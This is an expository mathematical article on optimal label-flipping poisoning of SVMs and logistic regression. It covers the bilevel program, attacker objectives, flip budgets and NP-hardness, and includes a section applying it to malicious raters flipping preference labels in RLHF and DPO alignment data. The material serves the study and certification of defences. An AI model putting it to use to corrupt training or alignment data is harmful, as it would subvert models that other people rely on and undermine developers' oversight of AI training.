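# Computing optimal label-flipping attacks on regularised learners: the bilevel program and projected gradient ascent

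## Regularised learning and attacks on its labels

A label-flipping attack corrupts a machine-learning model by changing labels in its training data. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects emails, labels each one as spam or not spam, and has a program fit a rule to the examples. Someone who can change some of those labels can change the rule without editing the emails or accessing the filter. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes such attacks as poisoning, which interferes with training, as distinct from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input so that a finished model misclassifies it.

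An attacker can rarely change every label. If they can change only fifty out of five thousand, they have to choose which fifty, and the effect of each change depends on the others because they all alter the same trained model. For one old and widely used family of learners, which includes support vector machines and logistic regression, finding the best set of changes can be written as an optimisation problem. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) formulated this problem for the whole family in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* and proposed an approximate way to solve it.

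### The learner

Binary classification sorts inputs into two classes. An input is a vector $x$ of $k$ numbers (for an email, perhaps how often each of $k$ words occurs), and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, called the bias, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Zhao and colleagues put a 1 at the front of every $x$ and $b$ at the front of the weight vector $w$, so the decision function is $f(x) = w\cdot x$.

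Training on $n$ labelled examples means finding the $w$ that solves

$$\min_w \; C\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)) + \tfrac12\|w\|^2 .$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the classifier does on one example. The second term, the regulariser, penalises large weights, which discourages the classifier from fitting a few unusual points too closely. The constant $C$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the regulariser. When $C$ is large, the classifier depends mostly on the training data, and when it is small, the weights shrink towards zero. A learner of this form is called a regularised empirical risk minimiser, where "empirical risk" means the loss on the training data.

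The usual losses depend on the example only through the margin $m = y f(x)$. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the point moves away from the boundary on the correct side. Flipping a label turns $m$ into $-m$. Here are three losses for a point with margin 2, and for the same point after a flip, with the model held still:

| Loss | Formula | Learner | At $m = 2$ | At $m = -2$ |
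|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | Support vector machine (SVM) | 0 | 3 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | Least-squares SVM | 1 | 9 |

The hinge loss is 0 once the margin reaches 1, while the logistic loss approaches 0 but never reaches it. The squared loss is positive whenever the margin differs from 1, even for a confident correct answer. Zhao and colleagues call their third loss the "squared hinge", but the formula they print is the plain square. A true squared hinge, $\max(0,1-m)^2$, would be 0 at a margin of 2.

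### Why training has exactly one answer

The gradient of a function of $w$ is the vector of its slopes, one per coordinate. It points in the direction in which the function rises fastest, and at the minimum of a smooth function it is zero. For most functions a zero gradient is weak evidence of a minimum, since it also occurs at peaks, at saddles and at the bottom of shallow dips. Convex functions are the exception. A function $g$ is convex if

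$$g(tu + (1-t)v) \le t\,g(u) + (1-t)\,g(v)$$

for all points $u$, $v$ and all $t$ between 0 and 1, so that a straight line joining two points of the graph never passes below the graph. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the practical reading: if an algorithm sits at one point and a lower point exists somewhere, the whole straight path towards it lies lower than the starting point, so nothing blocks a local search.

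All three losses are convex functions of $m$, and $m$ is linear in $w$, so the total loss is convex in $w$. (The hinge has no gradient at its kink, $m = 1$, but convexity does not require one.) A convex function can still have many minimisers. The regulariser rules this out by making the objective strongly convex. A function is strongly convex with constant $\mu > 0$ if the inequality above holds with a gap of at least $\mu\, t(1-t)\|u-v\|^2/2$. According to the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023), a function has this property exactly when it is the sum of a convex function and $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$. The learner's objective has this form, with $\mu = 1$.

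The minimiser is unique. If two different weight vectors $u$ and $v$ both reached the lowest value $p$, strong convexity with $t = \frac12$ would make the value at their midpoint at most $p - \|u-v\|^2/8$, which is below the minimum. A minimiser exists because the objective is continuous and strongly convex. Without the regulariser, one may not exist. If some $w$ separates the two classes perfectly, doubling $w$ always lowers the logistic loss, so no weight vector minimises it.

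This matters to an attacker because each choice of labels then leads to one model $w$, whatever solver the victim uses.

The treatment of the bias also affects whether the solution is unique. Zhao and colleagues fold $b$ into $w$ "without loss of generality", but if the penalty then covers the whole extended vector, the learner differs slightly from the standard SVM, which leaves $b$ unpenalised. Burges and Crisp studied the uniqueness of the standard SVM's solution in 1999, and an unpenalised $b$ can make that solution non-unique. For example, with two training points on a line, $x = 1$ labelled +1 and $x = -1$ labelled −1, and $C = 0.1$, the best weight is 0.2, but every $b$ from −0.8 to 0.8 gives the same objective, 0.18. The classifier puts both points in the positive class when $b = 0.5$ and both in the negative class when $b = -0.5$. Penalising $b$ as well leaves only $b = 0$, which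 classifies both points correctly. Practical training sets seldom balance so neatly, but the example shows why a theory of attacks should specify which version of the SVM it uses.

### Who can change a label

Engineers often buy or collect their labels from people they do not know. Zhao and colleagues give as examples crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the ratings that Netflix users give to films, and the "spam" and "not spam" buttons that email users press to update their service's filter. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, add PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts users to check its verdicts. They also mention a case in which the adversary runs the source of the data. Researchers train detectors of paid online manipulation on records from the websites that organise it, and the administrators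 of those sites can falsify the records. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, see a general departure from traditional security, which keeps outsiders out, because the makers of datasets often invite outsiders to contribute.

Spammers have tried to corrupt labels in practice. Bursztein (2018), of Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large campaigns of this kind against Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The report shows that attackers have both the motive and the access to flip labels, but it gives no figure for the effect on the filter. The spammers seem to have relied on volume, and nothing in the report suggests that they computed which emails to mislabel.

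The question has come up again with language models. After the first stages of training, developers commonly show human raters two answers to the same prompt and record which each rater prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a more direct variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO), then adjusts the model to favour the preferred kind of answer. The rater's verdict is a ±1 label. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious rater who can choose the verdict but cannot alter the prompt or the answers, and argue that this is the most realistic form of attack on preference data.

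The resemblance to older classifiers goes further than the ±1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study DPO for log-linear models, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, and write its objective as a regularised logistic loss. A change of variables makes the match exact. Let $x$ be the difference between the features of the two answers, multiplied by DPO's temperature constant $\beta$. Let $w$ be the difference between the new parameters and those of the reference model from which training starts. The objective becomes

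$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot x_i}\right) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

which is logistic regression with $C = 1/\lambda$. Strong convexity and the single trained answer come with it. A full language model adjusts its features during training as well, and then neither property holds, so the correspondence is exact only when everything below the last layer stays frozen.

### What the attacker may do, and know

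The attacker in this literature can change labels but cannot alter inputs or add examples, which is a serious handicap. NIST observes that an attacker who controls labels can get a chosen prediction simply by inserting several examples with the desired label. An attacker limited to flipping labels must use the inputs already in the dataset, and none of these may be near the case of interest.

A budget $B$ caps the number of flips. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) allows each label its own weight and caps the total weight of the flips, but its experiments set every weight to 1, and later work mostly kept the plain count. The paper writes $C$ for the budget and $\gamma$ for the constant usually called $C$. Equal weights are a simplification. A crowd worker, for example, can falsify only the labels of items assigned to her, so a budget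 that covers the whole training set better fits a corrupt insider or an intruder in the database. Kusaka and colleagues instead look for the fewest flips that achieve a given result.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two aims an attacker may have. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy in general, as a company might want to do to a competitor's recommender system. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants particular predictions on certain inputs. For example, a spammer needs his own emails to get through and may not care about the rest. NIST uses the same two terms, but for poisoning it defines integrity slightly more narrowly, as changing predictions on a small set of target inputs, while Zhao and colleagues allow any set of inputs and any pattern of desired predictions.

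Most of these papers also assume that the attacker knows every input, every label, the loss and the value of $C$. Few real attackers know this much. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume it because they want to measure the largest damage an SVM can suffer, and NIST likewise justifies such "white-box" assumptions as a way to test a system against the worst case. This justification holds only if someone actually finds the worst case. A good but imperfect attack proves that damage of a certain size is possible, but a better choice of flips might do twice as much, and a defender who wants reassurance needs to know whether it would.

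Malicious flips also differ from an equal number of ordinary annotation errors. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) note that existing work on robust preference training mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data, whereas an adversary chooses flips for their joint effect. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert made much the same criticism of work on classifiers in 2012.

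### An optimisation problem with another inside it

The attacker chooses labels, the victim trains a model on them, and the attacker's success depends on that model. This is a bilevel program, which is an optimisation problem (the upper level) in which some of the variables must solve a second optimisation problem (the lower level).

A toll bridge gives a small example. The owner sets a toll of $t$ euros per crossing. A commuter then decides how many times a week to cross, $x$, so as to maximise her benefit less what she pays, which we may take to be $10x - \frac12x^2 - tx$. The owner's problem is

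$$\max_{t}\; t\,x \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \in \arg\max_{x' \ge 0}\; \left(10x' - \tfrac12 x'^2 - t x'\right).$$

For any toll $t$ up to 10, the commuter's best answer is $x = 10 - t$. The owner's income is therefore $t(10-t)$, which is highest at a toll of 5, when the commuter crosses five times a week and pays 25 euros. If the toll is 2, the commuter crosses eight times. If the owner assumes this number is fixed, each extra euro of toll appears to add eight euros of income, and the owner expects 80 euros from a toll of 10. The actual income would be zero, because the commuter would not cross at that price.

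An attacker who ranks labels by their effect on the current model makes the same mistake as the bridge owner. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert warn that a single flip may alter the classifier, so a greedy choice based on the current classifier is unreliable. The bridge problem is easier because the commuter's response has a short formula. An SVM's response to new labels has no such formula, so a solver must compute it each time. The attacker also faces thousands of yes-or-no choices, while the owner adjusts a single toll. Goldblum and colleagues observe that data poisoning in general has this two-level form, and they treat many attacks not presented this way as heuristics for the same problem.

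The study of label flips in this form began with SVMs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data could subvert an SVM, and proposed a correction to the learner as a defence. They chose flips with a heuristic; a year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated the choice as a bilevel program with a budget. The two groups' joint paper, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2015 and posted to arXiv only in 2022, improved both earlier attacks and added two more, one of which lets labels take values between −1 and +1 during the search. Zhao and colleagues objected in 2017 that all this work covered a single kind of learner, a single aim (lower accuracy) and an attacker who knows everything. They extended the program to any learner of the regularised form above and to any pattern of predictions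 the attacker might want, and proposed computing flips against a substitute model when the victim's own is hidden.

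## The attacker's problem as a bilevel program over labels

Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's problem as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{z}\quad & \frac{w\cdot w^*}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & w \in \arg\min_{v}\; C\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y'_i,\, v\cdot x_i) + \tfrac12\|v\|^2, \\
& \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \le B, \\
& y'_i = y_i(1-2z_i) \quad \text{for every } i, \\
& z_i \in \{0,1\} \quad \text{for every } i.
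\end{aligned}$$

The attacker controls only $z$, the flip vector, which has one entry per training point. An entry of 1 changes the label $y_i$ to $-y_i$, and an entry of 0 leaves it alone. The sum of the entries is the number of flips, which cannot exceed the budget $B$. The victim then trains $w$ on the contaminated labels $y'$. The top line is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a target model $w^*$, the weight vector the attacker wants to push the victim towards. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

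The second line makes the program bilevel. Without it, the attacker could set $w = w^*$. The last line makes the program mixed-integer, because the entries of $z$ must be whole numbers while those of $w$ can be any real numbers. Allowing each $z_i$ to take any value from 0 to 1 relaxes the program, so a label can be, say, 30% flipped.

Each choice of labels gives one trained model, so $w$ is a function $w(z)$, and the attacker has to maximise the cosine similarity between $w(z)$ and $w^*$ over the allowed flip vectors. This is usually called the implicit function reformulation, as Stein and Zemkoho (2026) explain in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*. The problem is difficult because $w(z)$ generally has no known formula, although the attacker can compute its value for any given $z$ by training a model.

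In principle, an attacker could train a model for every allowed $z$ and keep the best. With 100 training points, there are 79,375,496 ways to flip at most five labels, of which 75,287,520 flip exactly five. At a millisecond per training run, this search takes about 22 hours. Flipping exactly ten labels gives about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ choices, which would take almost 550 years to search at the same speed. For fifty labels out of five thousand, the number of choices is around $2 \times 10^{120}$. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) give this search over subsets as their reason for using a heuristic in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*.

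A problem with many candidates can still be easy. Sorting quickly finds the fifty largest of five thousand numbers, even though that problem has just as many candidates as this one. Sorting would also work here if each flip had a fixed effect, but the effects interact through training, and Xiao and colleagues class their version of the problem as NP-hard.

### Where the target comes from

For an integrity attack, Zhao and colleagues let the attacker train a linear classifier on the chosen inputs with the labels it wants, and use the resulting weights as $w^*$. The inputs can include some that the attacker has no preference about.

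For an availability attack, the attacker obtains the target model by training on the victim's whole dataset with every label reversed. This extra training run is unnecessary with the three losses considered here. They depend only on $y\,w\cdot x$, so reversing all the labels has the same effect as reversing $w$, and the target is exactly $-w_0$, where $w_0$ is the model trained on the clean labels. In this formulation, the attack therefore tries to turn the victim's model as far as possible from $w_0$. The cosine between the victim's model and the target starts at its minimum of −1, where its gradient is zero, and would reach 1 if the attacker could flip every label.

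The idea of a target model comes from *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), which constructs its targets by editing data and retraining. One hypothetical attacker wanted wine quality to appear to depend only on alcohol content, so Mei and Zhu relabelled 1,600 wines by whether their alcohol content was above average and trained an SVM on the new labels. Another attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", so Mei and Zhu set that word's frequency to zero in every email and trained a logistic regression. Both goals concern the model's weights, so a target vector expresses them well.

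Goals about predictions suit the cosine objective less well. Suppose first that the attacker wants one input $\tilde x$ in the positive class. Training on this single example gives a $w^*$ that is a positive multiple of $\tilde x$, so the cosine between $w$ and $w^*$ is positive exactly when $w\cdot\tilde x$ is. The attack with the highest cosine therefore succeeds whenever any attack within the budget does. The only waste is in flips that raise the cosine after $\tilde x$ is already in the positive class.

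With two inputs the reduction can pick the wrong attack. Say a spammer wants two emails, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, in the positive class. (Leave out the bias here.) By symmetry the target is proportional to $(1,1,0)$. Now suppose that the spammer's budget allows two results:

| Trained model | Cosine with the target | Score of first email | Score of second email |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -0.1, 0)$ | 0.63 | 1 | −0.1 |
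| $(0.1, 0.1, 1)$ | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second model lets both emails through and the first lets only one through, yet the first has a much higher cosine. The large third weight lowers the second model's cosine even though neither email contains the third word. Many weight vectors would satisfy the spammer, but the formulation fixes one as the target before anyone has checked which of them label flips can produce.

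The target $w^*$ is linear, so it also misses some of the predictions the attacker wants whenever no linear classifier can make them all. Zhao and colleagues describe $w^*$ as the linear classifier closest to the wanted predictions, where "closest" means that it minimises a regularised loss on the inputs the attacker chose. Other inputs or another value of $C$ would give a different target.

An attacker can specify what the trained model should do instead of choosing a target vector. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives a general form of this problem, in which the attacker looks for a small change to the training set that makes the trained model meet a stated condition, such as assigning a chosen class to a chosen test item. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) solve a problem of this type to find label errors in training data. They have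 a few examples whose labels an expert has verified, and they look for the smallest set of label changes that makes the retrained model predict these labels correctly. They treat the changed labels as suspected errors. This is an integrity attack except for the motive and a requirement that the new model also agree with the new training labels. To make the problem solvable, they replace the condition that the model predicts the verified labels correctly with the loss on the trusted examples.

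### Other things an attacker could maximise

The table lists the main alternatives for the top line of the program, each written as a quantity to maximise. The last column matters because doubling $w$ does not change a linear classifier's predictions.

| Objective | Formula | Does it change if $w$ doubles? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a target | $w\cdot w^*/(\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert)$ | No |
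| Closeness to a target | $-\tfrac12\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Loss on clean data | $\sum_i L(y_i, w\cdot x_i)$ | Yes |
| Number of test errors | count of test points with $y_t\,w\cdot x_t < 0$ | No |
| Score of one test point | $c\,w\cdot x_t$, where $c$ is the wanted class | Yes, but its sign does not |
| Training loss on the contaminated labels | $C\sum_i L(y'_i, w\cdot x_i)+\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Yes |

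Mei and Zhu used the squared distance to the target. A victim's model with the same direction as $w^*$ but half its length makes the same predictions, yet under squared distance the attack counts as a partial failure. Contradictory labels tend to shrink $w$, so an attacker who flips labels may be unable to match the target's length. The cosine therefore seems the better choice for this purpose.

The size of $w$ matters if the victim uses more than the predicted class. In logistic regression, doubling $w$ can raise an email's score from 1 to 2, and so its spam probability from 73% to 88%, without changing the cosine. A filter that blocks only emails with a spam probability above 80% would block the email in the second case but not the first. The cosine is also undefined when $w=0$, which happens, for example, if the training set consists of two identical spam emails and the attacker flips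 the label of one.

The bias causes more trouble because it is part of $w$ and so enters the cosine as one more coordinate. Take one-dimensional inputs and classifiers of the form $f(x) = x + b$, with parameter vectors $(b, 1)$. The vectors for boundaries at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ are $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which are at right angles. For boundaries at $x=1$ and $x=100$, the cosine is 0.71. By this measure, moving the boundary by 2 is a bigger change than moving it by 99. Leaving the bias out would be worse, since all parallel boundaries would then have a cosine of 1, however far apart they were.

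Units matter in the same way. If the four training points are $(\pm 10, \pm 0.1)$, each labelled by the sign of its first coordinate, the clean model points along $(1,0)$, and a model rotated 60 degrees from it still classifies all four correctly. If the points are $(\pm 0.1, \pm 10)$ instead, a rotation of one degree misclassifies two of them. An availability attack that maximises the angle therefore maximises a quantity only loosely related to accuracy, unless the features have comparable scales.

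Loss on clean data is closer to what an availability attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues maximise the contaminated model's hinge loss on the original labels plus the victim's regulariser $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, although their ALFA heuristic uses a different, easier objective. Including the regulariser is a little odd, since it rewards the attacker for large weights even if the model makes no mistakes. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) leave it out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, which studies injected points instead of flips. They argue that the regulariser is part of the defender's training procedure and is unrelated to the attacker's success.

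Both groups measure the loss on the clean version of the training set. With a flexible kernel, this can make an attack look more effective than it is. A learner that memorises $B$ flipped labels makes $B$ errors on the clean training data, and perhaps none on new inputs. Paudice and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate validation set, but this requires the attacker to have one.

On either kind of data, loss is only a proxy for the number of errors. A single point with margin −9 has a hinge loss of 10, while nine points with margin −0.1 each have a combined loss of 9.9. An attacker who maximises hinge loss would therefore prefer misclassifying the single point, even though that causes fewer errors.

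Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) count changed predictions directly in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. They study very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs with a particular kernel, and consider two attackers. The first tries to change the prediction for a single test point by minimising its score in favour of its original class, and succeeds if the score turns negative. The second chooses one set of flips for the whole test set to maximise the number of predictions that change. This count has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a point crosses the boundary and then jumps, so they give each test point its own binary variable.

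The two objectives lead to very different conclusions about the same models. On a two-class citation dataset with twenty labelled points, an attacker with a 20% budget can flip four labels. For the graph networks that Sabanayagam and colleagues compare, no test prediction is provably safe from an attacker who targets it alone. But any single set of four flips leaves more than 40% of the predictions unchanged, so treating the first result as the damage from one attack would greatly overestimate that damage.

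### The learner's own training loss

The last objective in the table is attractive for a mathematical reason. To use it in the relaxation, let a partly flipped point contribute a mixture of its two possible losses, as Zhang and colleagues do, and define

$$V(z)=\min_{w}\;\Big[\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((1-z_i)\,L(y_i, w\cdot x_i)+z_i\,L(-y_i, w\cdot x_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is the lowest training loss the learner can reach on the contaminated labels. For any fixed $w$, the expression in square brackets is affine in $z$: it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each $z_i$. So $V$ is the minimum of a family of affine functions, one for each $w$.

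A minimum of affine functions is concave, meaning that the line segment joining any two points of its graph never passes above the graph. To see this, take two flip vectors $a$ and $c$, and let $w$ be the model trained at their midpoint. With $w$ fixed, the bracket is affine, so its value at the midpoint is the average of its values at $a$ and $c$. Retraining at $a$ and $c$ can only lower those two values, so they are at least $V(a)$ and $V(c)$. Therefore $V$ at the midpoint is at least the average of $V(a)$ and $V(c)$, and the same argument works for any other point between them.

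Maximising a concave function over the relaxed flip vectors is a tractable problem, since every local maximum is a global one. The slope is easy to compute as well:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i}= C\,\big[L(-y_i, w\cdot x_i)-L(y_i, w\cdot x_i)\big],$$

with $w$ held at its trained value. For the logistic loss, the difference in brackets is just the point's margin, so the labels that raise the training loss fastest are the ones the model gets right most confidently. The toll-bridge owner went wrong by holding the commuter's response fixed. Doing the same is correct here, because attacker and learner are working on the same function. A small adjustment of $w$ does not change the value of a function that $w$ already minimises, at least to first order.

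For attacks that inject new points, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) both use the total loss on clean and injected data as an upper bound on the loss on the clean data. The bound holds because losses are never negative, so adding points cannot reduce the total. The attacker's and the learner's problems then share one objective, and gradient methods can solve the combined problem efficiently.

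However, the bound fails for flips, because a flip removes the original example from the training set and the total no longer includes its clean loss. For example, suppose there is one training point, $x=1$ with label +1, and the learner uses squared loss with $C=1$. The trained weight is $w=\tfrac23(1-2z)$, and the two objectives are as follows.

| | $w$ | Contaminated training loss $V(z)$ | Clean loss $(1-w)^2$ |
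|---|---|---|---|
| No flip, $z=0$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Half flip, $z=\tfrac12$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full flip, $z=1$ | −0.67 | 0.33 | 2.78 |

For any dataset, flipping all the labels turns $w_0$ into $-w_0$. This reverses the classifier, which is the best outcome for an availability attacker, but leaves the training loss $V$ unchanged. An attacker who maximises $V$ gets a learner that fits contradictory labels poorly but may still predict the clean labels correctly. With a small budget, maximising $V$ is closer to the availability attacker's aim, because $V$ still includes the clean losses of all the unflipped points.

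In the example, the relaxed problem has its maximum at half a flip, which no attacker can carry out, and rounding up or down gives a third of the relaxed maximum value. That maximum value is still an upper limit on $V$ for real attacks.

Clean loss is not concave in general. In the example it equals $(1+4z)^2/9$, which is convex. The same is true of every least-squares classifier without a hidden bias term, because in the relaxation its weights have the formula

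$$w(z)=\Big(X^{\top}X+\tfrac{1}{2C}I\Big)^{-1}X^{\top}y',$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The weights are affine in $z$, and the clean squared loss is a convex function of the weights. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and when $B$ is a whole number the corners are ordinary flip vectors. So the relaxation has a genuine attack among its best solutions, but a local search can get stuck at any number of inferior corners. For the hinge and logistic losses $w(z)$ is not affine, and nothing guarantees even this much structure.

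The proof of concavity also depends on using a mixture of losses. Substituting the fractional label $y_i(1-2z_i)$ into the hinge or logistic loss instead gives the same values at $z_i=0$ and $z_i=1$, but for a fixed $w$ the result is convex in $z_i$ and not affine, so the proof fails.

### When several models fit equally well

The program assumes that the labels determine a single $w$ for the victim. If several models share the lowest training loss, the attacker's problem is ambiguous unless it specifies which one the victim will choose. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe two standard answers. In the optimistic reading, the victim chooses the tied model that is best for the attacker, and in the pessimistic reading, the one that is worst for the attacker.

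The earlier example of an SVM with an unpenalised bias shows how much the optimistic and pessimistic readings can differ. There the weight is 0.2 and any bias from −0.8 to 0.8 is optimal, so the score of the negative example, $x=-1$, can be anything from −1 to 0.6. Suppose an attacker wants this example classified as positive. With no labels flipped, the attack succeeds under the optimistic reading and fails under the pessimistic one.

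When the whole extended vector is penalised, as in the program of Zhao and colleagues, the trained model is unique and the two readings are equivalent. Where they differ, a defender who wants an upper bound on the damage should use the optimistic reading, because it resolves every tie in the attacker's favour. Mei and Zhu adopt this reading implicitly by letting the attacker minimise over the data and the trained model together.

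The pessimistic reading is usually harder to solve. Pujara and Sinha call it effectively a three-level task, because the solver must also find the worst of the learner's optimal models. Stein and Zemkoho have since shown how to write many such problems with a single level, and argue that they need not be harder than optimistic ones. They also note that a pessimistic problem can lack an optimal solution, because the upper-level objective can approach a value that no choice attains. This cannot happen when the attacker flips whole labels, because there are only finitely many flip vectors.

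Ties between dual solutions do no harm when they all give the same predictions. Many solvers represent the SVM by dual coefficients $\alpha$, non-negative weights on the training points from which $w$ can be computed. Burges and Crisp (1999) note in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that $\alpha$ may not be unique even when $w$ is. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore let their attacker choose among all optimal $\alpha$. Their SVM has no bias, and every optimal $\alpha$ gives the same $w$ and predictions, so the attacker gains nothing from the choice.

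### What a flip costs

The constraint $\sum_i z_i \le B$ measures the attacker's effort by the number of flipped labels, and the best attack can depend on how effort is measured. Mei and Zhu show this with a regression on 101 years of records of the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, which falls by about 0.1 days a year. Their attacker alters the records to hide the warming trend. The best attack spreads small changes over the years if effort is the sum of the squared changes, but alters a single year if effort is the sum of the absolute changes.

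Xiao, Xiao and Eckert allow each label its own weight $c_i$, so the constraint on flips becomes $\sum_i c_i z_i \le B$. The weight could reflect the risk of discovery. Paudice and colleagues expect strong attacks to flip points far from the decision boundary, where the new labels differ from those of their neighbours and look like outliers. If all weights are equal, these flips count no more toward $B$ than inconspicuous ones, so the computed attack may be easier to detect than a slightly weaker one.

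The attacker can also fix the goal and minimise the number of flips needed to reach it, as in the attack of Kusaka and colleagues. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) look for the fewest flips that change a given test prediction. The prediction is certain to withstand any smaller number of flips. A solver for the budgeted problem can find this minimum by increasing the budget until an attack succeeds, which suits a defender who doesn't know how many labels an attacker controls.

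## When the optimal flips are hard to find and when they are easy

Some versions of the attacker's problem are about as hard as one would expect from the number of candidate flips, while others can be solved just by sorting. The difficulty depends on how a flip enters the training objective and on what the attacker wants from the trained model.

### What one flip does to the training objective

Hold the model at some $w$ and flip one label. The point's margin $m = y\,w\cdot x$ becomes $-m$, so its loss changes by $L(-m)-L(m)$, with $L$ written as a function of the margin. For the logistic loss, $1+e^{m}=e^{m}(1+e^{-m})$, and therefore

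$$\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m}) = m .$$

For the squared loss,

$$(1+m)^2-(1-m)^2 = 4m .$$

For the hinge loss, the change depends on whether either of the two losses is zero:

$$\max(0,1+m)-\max(0,1-m)=\begin{cases} m+1 & \text{if } m>1,\\ 2m & \text{if } -1\le m\le 1,\\ m-1 & \text{if } m<-1.\end{cases}$$

Under the logistic and squared losses the change is a multiple of $m$, which is linear in $w$. Let $J_0$ be the training objective with clean labels. With the logistic loss, the objective after a set of flips $z$ is

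$$J_z(w)=J_0(w)+C\,w\cdot s(z),\qquad s(z)=\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,y_i x_i .$$

The squared loss gives the same formula with $4C$ in place of $C$. So the flips affect training only through $s(z)$, a vector that has one entry per feature however many training points there are. Two sets of flips with the same $s(z)$ produce the same model, even if they flip entirely different labels.

The hinge loss can't be summarised this way because the effect of a flip depends on the margin $m$. A flip adds $2m$ to the loss when $m$ is between −1 and 1. Outside that range it adds $m$ plus or minus a constant, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is half as large. Retraining changes the margins, so the attacker does not know in advance which points will end up inside the range.

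### Forcing a particular model

Suppose the attacker wants logistic regression to end at exactly the weight vector $v$. Because the objective is strongly convex, this happens if and only if its gradient at $v$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,y_i x_i = -\frac1C\nabla J_0(v).$$

The attacker can compute the right-hand side from the clean data, and must then choose some of the vectors $y_i x_i$ that add up to it. With a single feature, this is the subset-sum problem, which is to find some numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

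The SVM leads to a similar problem. Once the attacker fixes the target $v$, the margins at $v$ are known, and each flip adds either $C y_i x_i$ or twice that to the gradient. If a point's margin is exactly 1 or −1, its contribution can take a range of values because the hinge has a kink there. Changing the target changes which vectors are doubled, whereas for logistic regression the vectors are the same for every target.

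Subset sum is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

The simplest target is $v=0$, where all the margins are zero, the loss has the same slope at every point, and the gradient vanishes exactly when $\sum_i y'_i x_i=0$. Suppose there is one feature and five training points at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, all labelled +1. Flipping either the labels of 7 and 8 or the other three labels gives $w=0$, because $4+5+6=7+8$. If the last point is at 9 instead of 8, no set of flips works, because the total is odd. With one feature that takes whole-number values, finding the flips means dividing the values into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is also NP-hard.

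A short derivation shows that the cosine program of Zhao and colleagues is also NP-hard, at least without a bias term. The training set has a point $(a_i,0)$ for each number $a_i$ in a partition problem, plus the point $(0,1)$, all labelled +1. The target is $w^*=(0,1)$, the direction for an attacker who wants the single input $(0,1)$ to be classified as positive. No training point has both features non-zero, so training sets the two weights independently. The second weight is positive if the attacker does not flip the label of $(0,1)$. The first is zero exactly when the flipped and unflipped numbers have equal sums, so the cosine can reach 1 if and only if such a split exists. The argument works for all three losses because each has a non-zero slope at margin 0.

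In this construction, the learner assigns the input $(0,1)$ to the positive class before the attacker flips any labels, so an attacker who cared only about that prediction would not need to flip any. All the difficulty comes from maximising the cosine.

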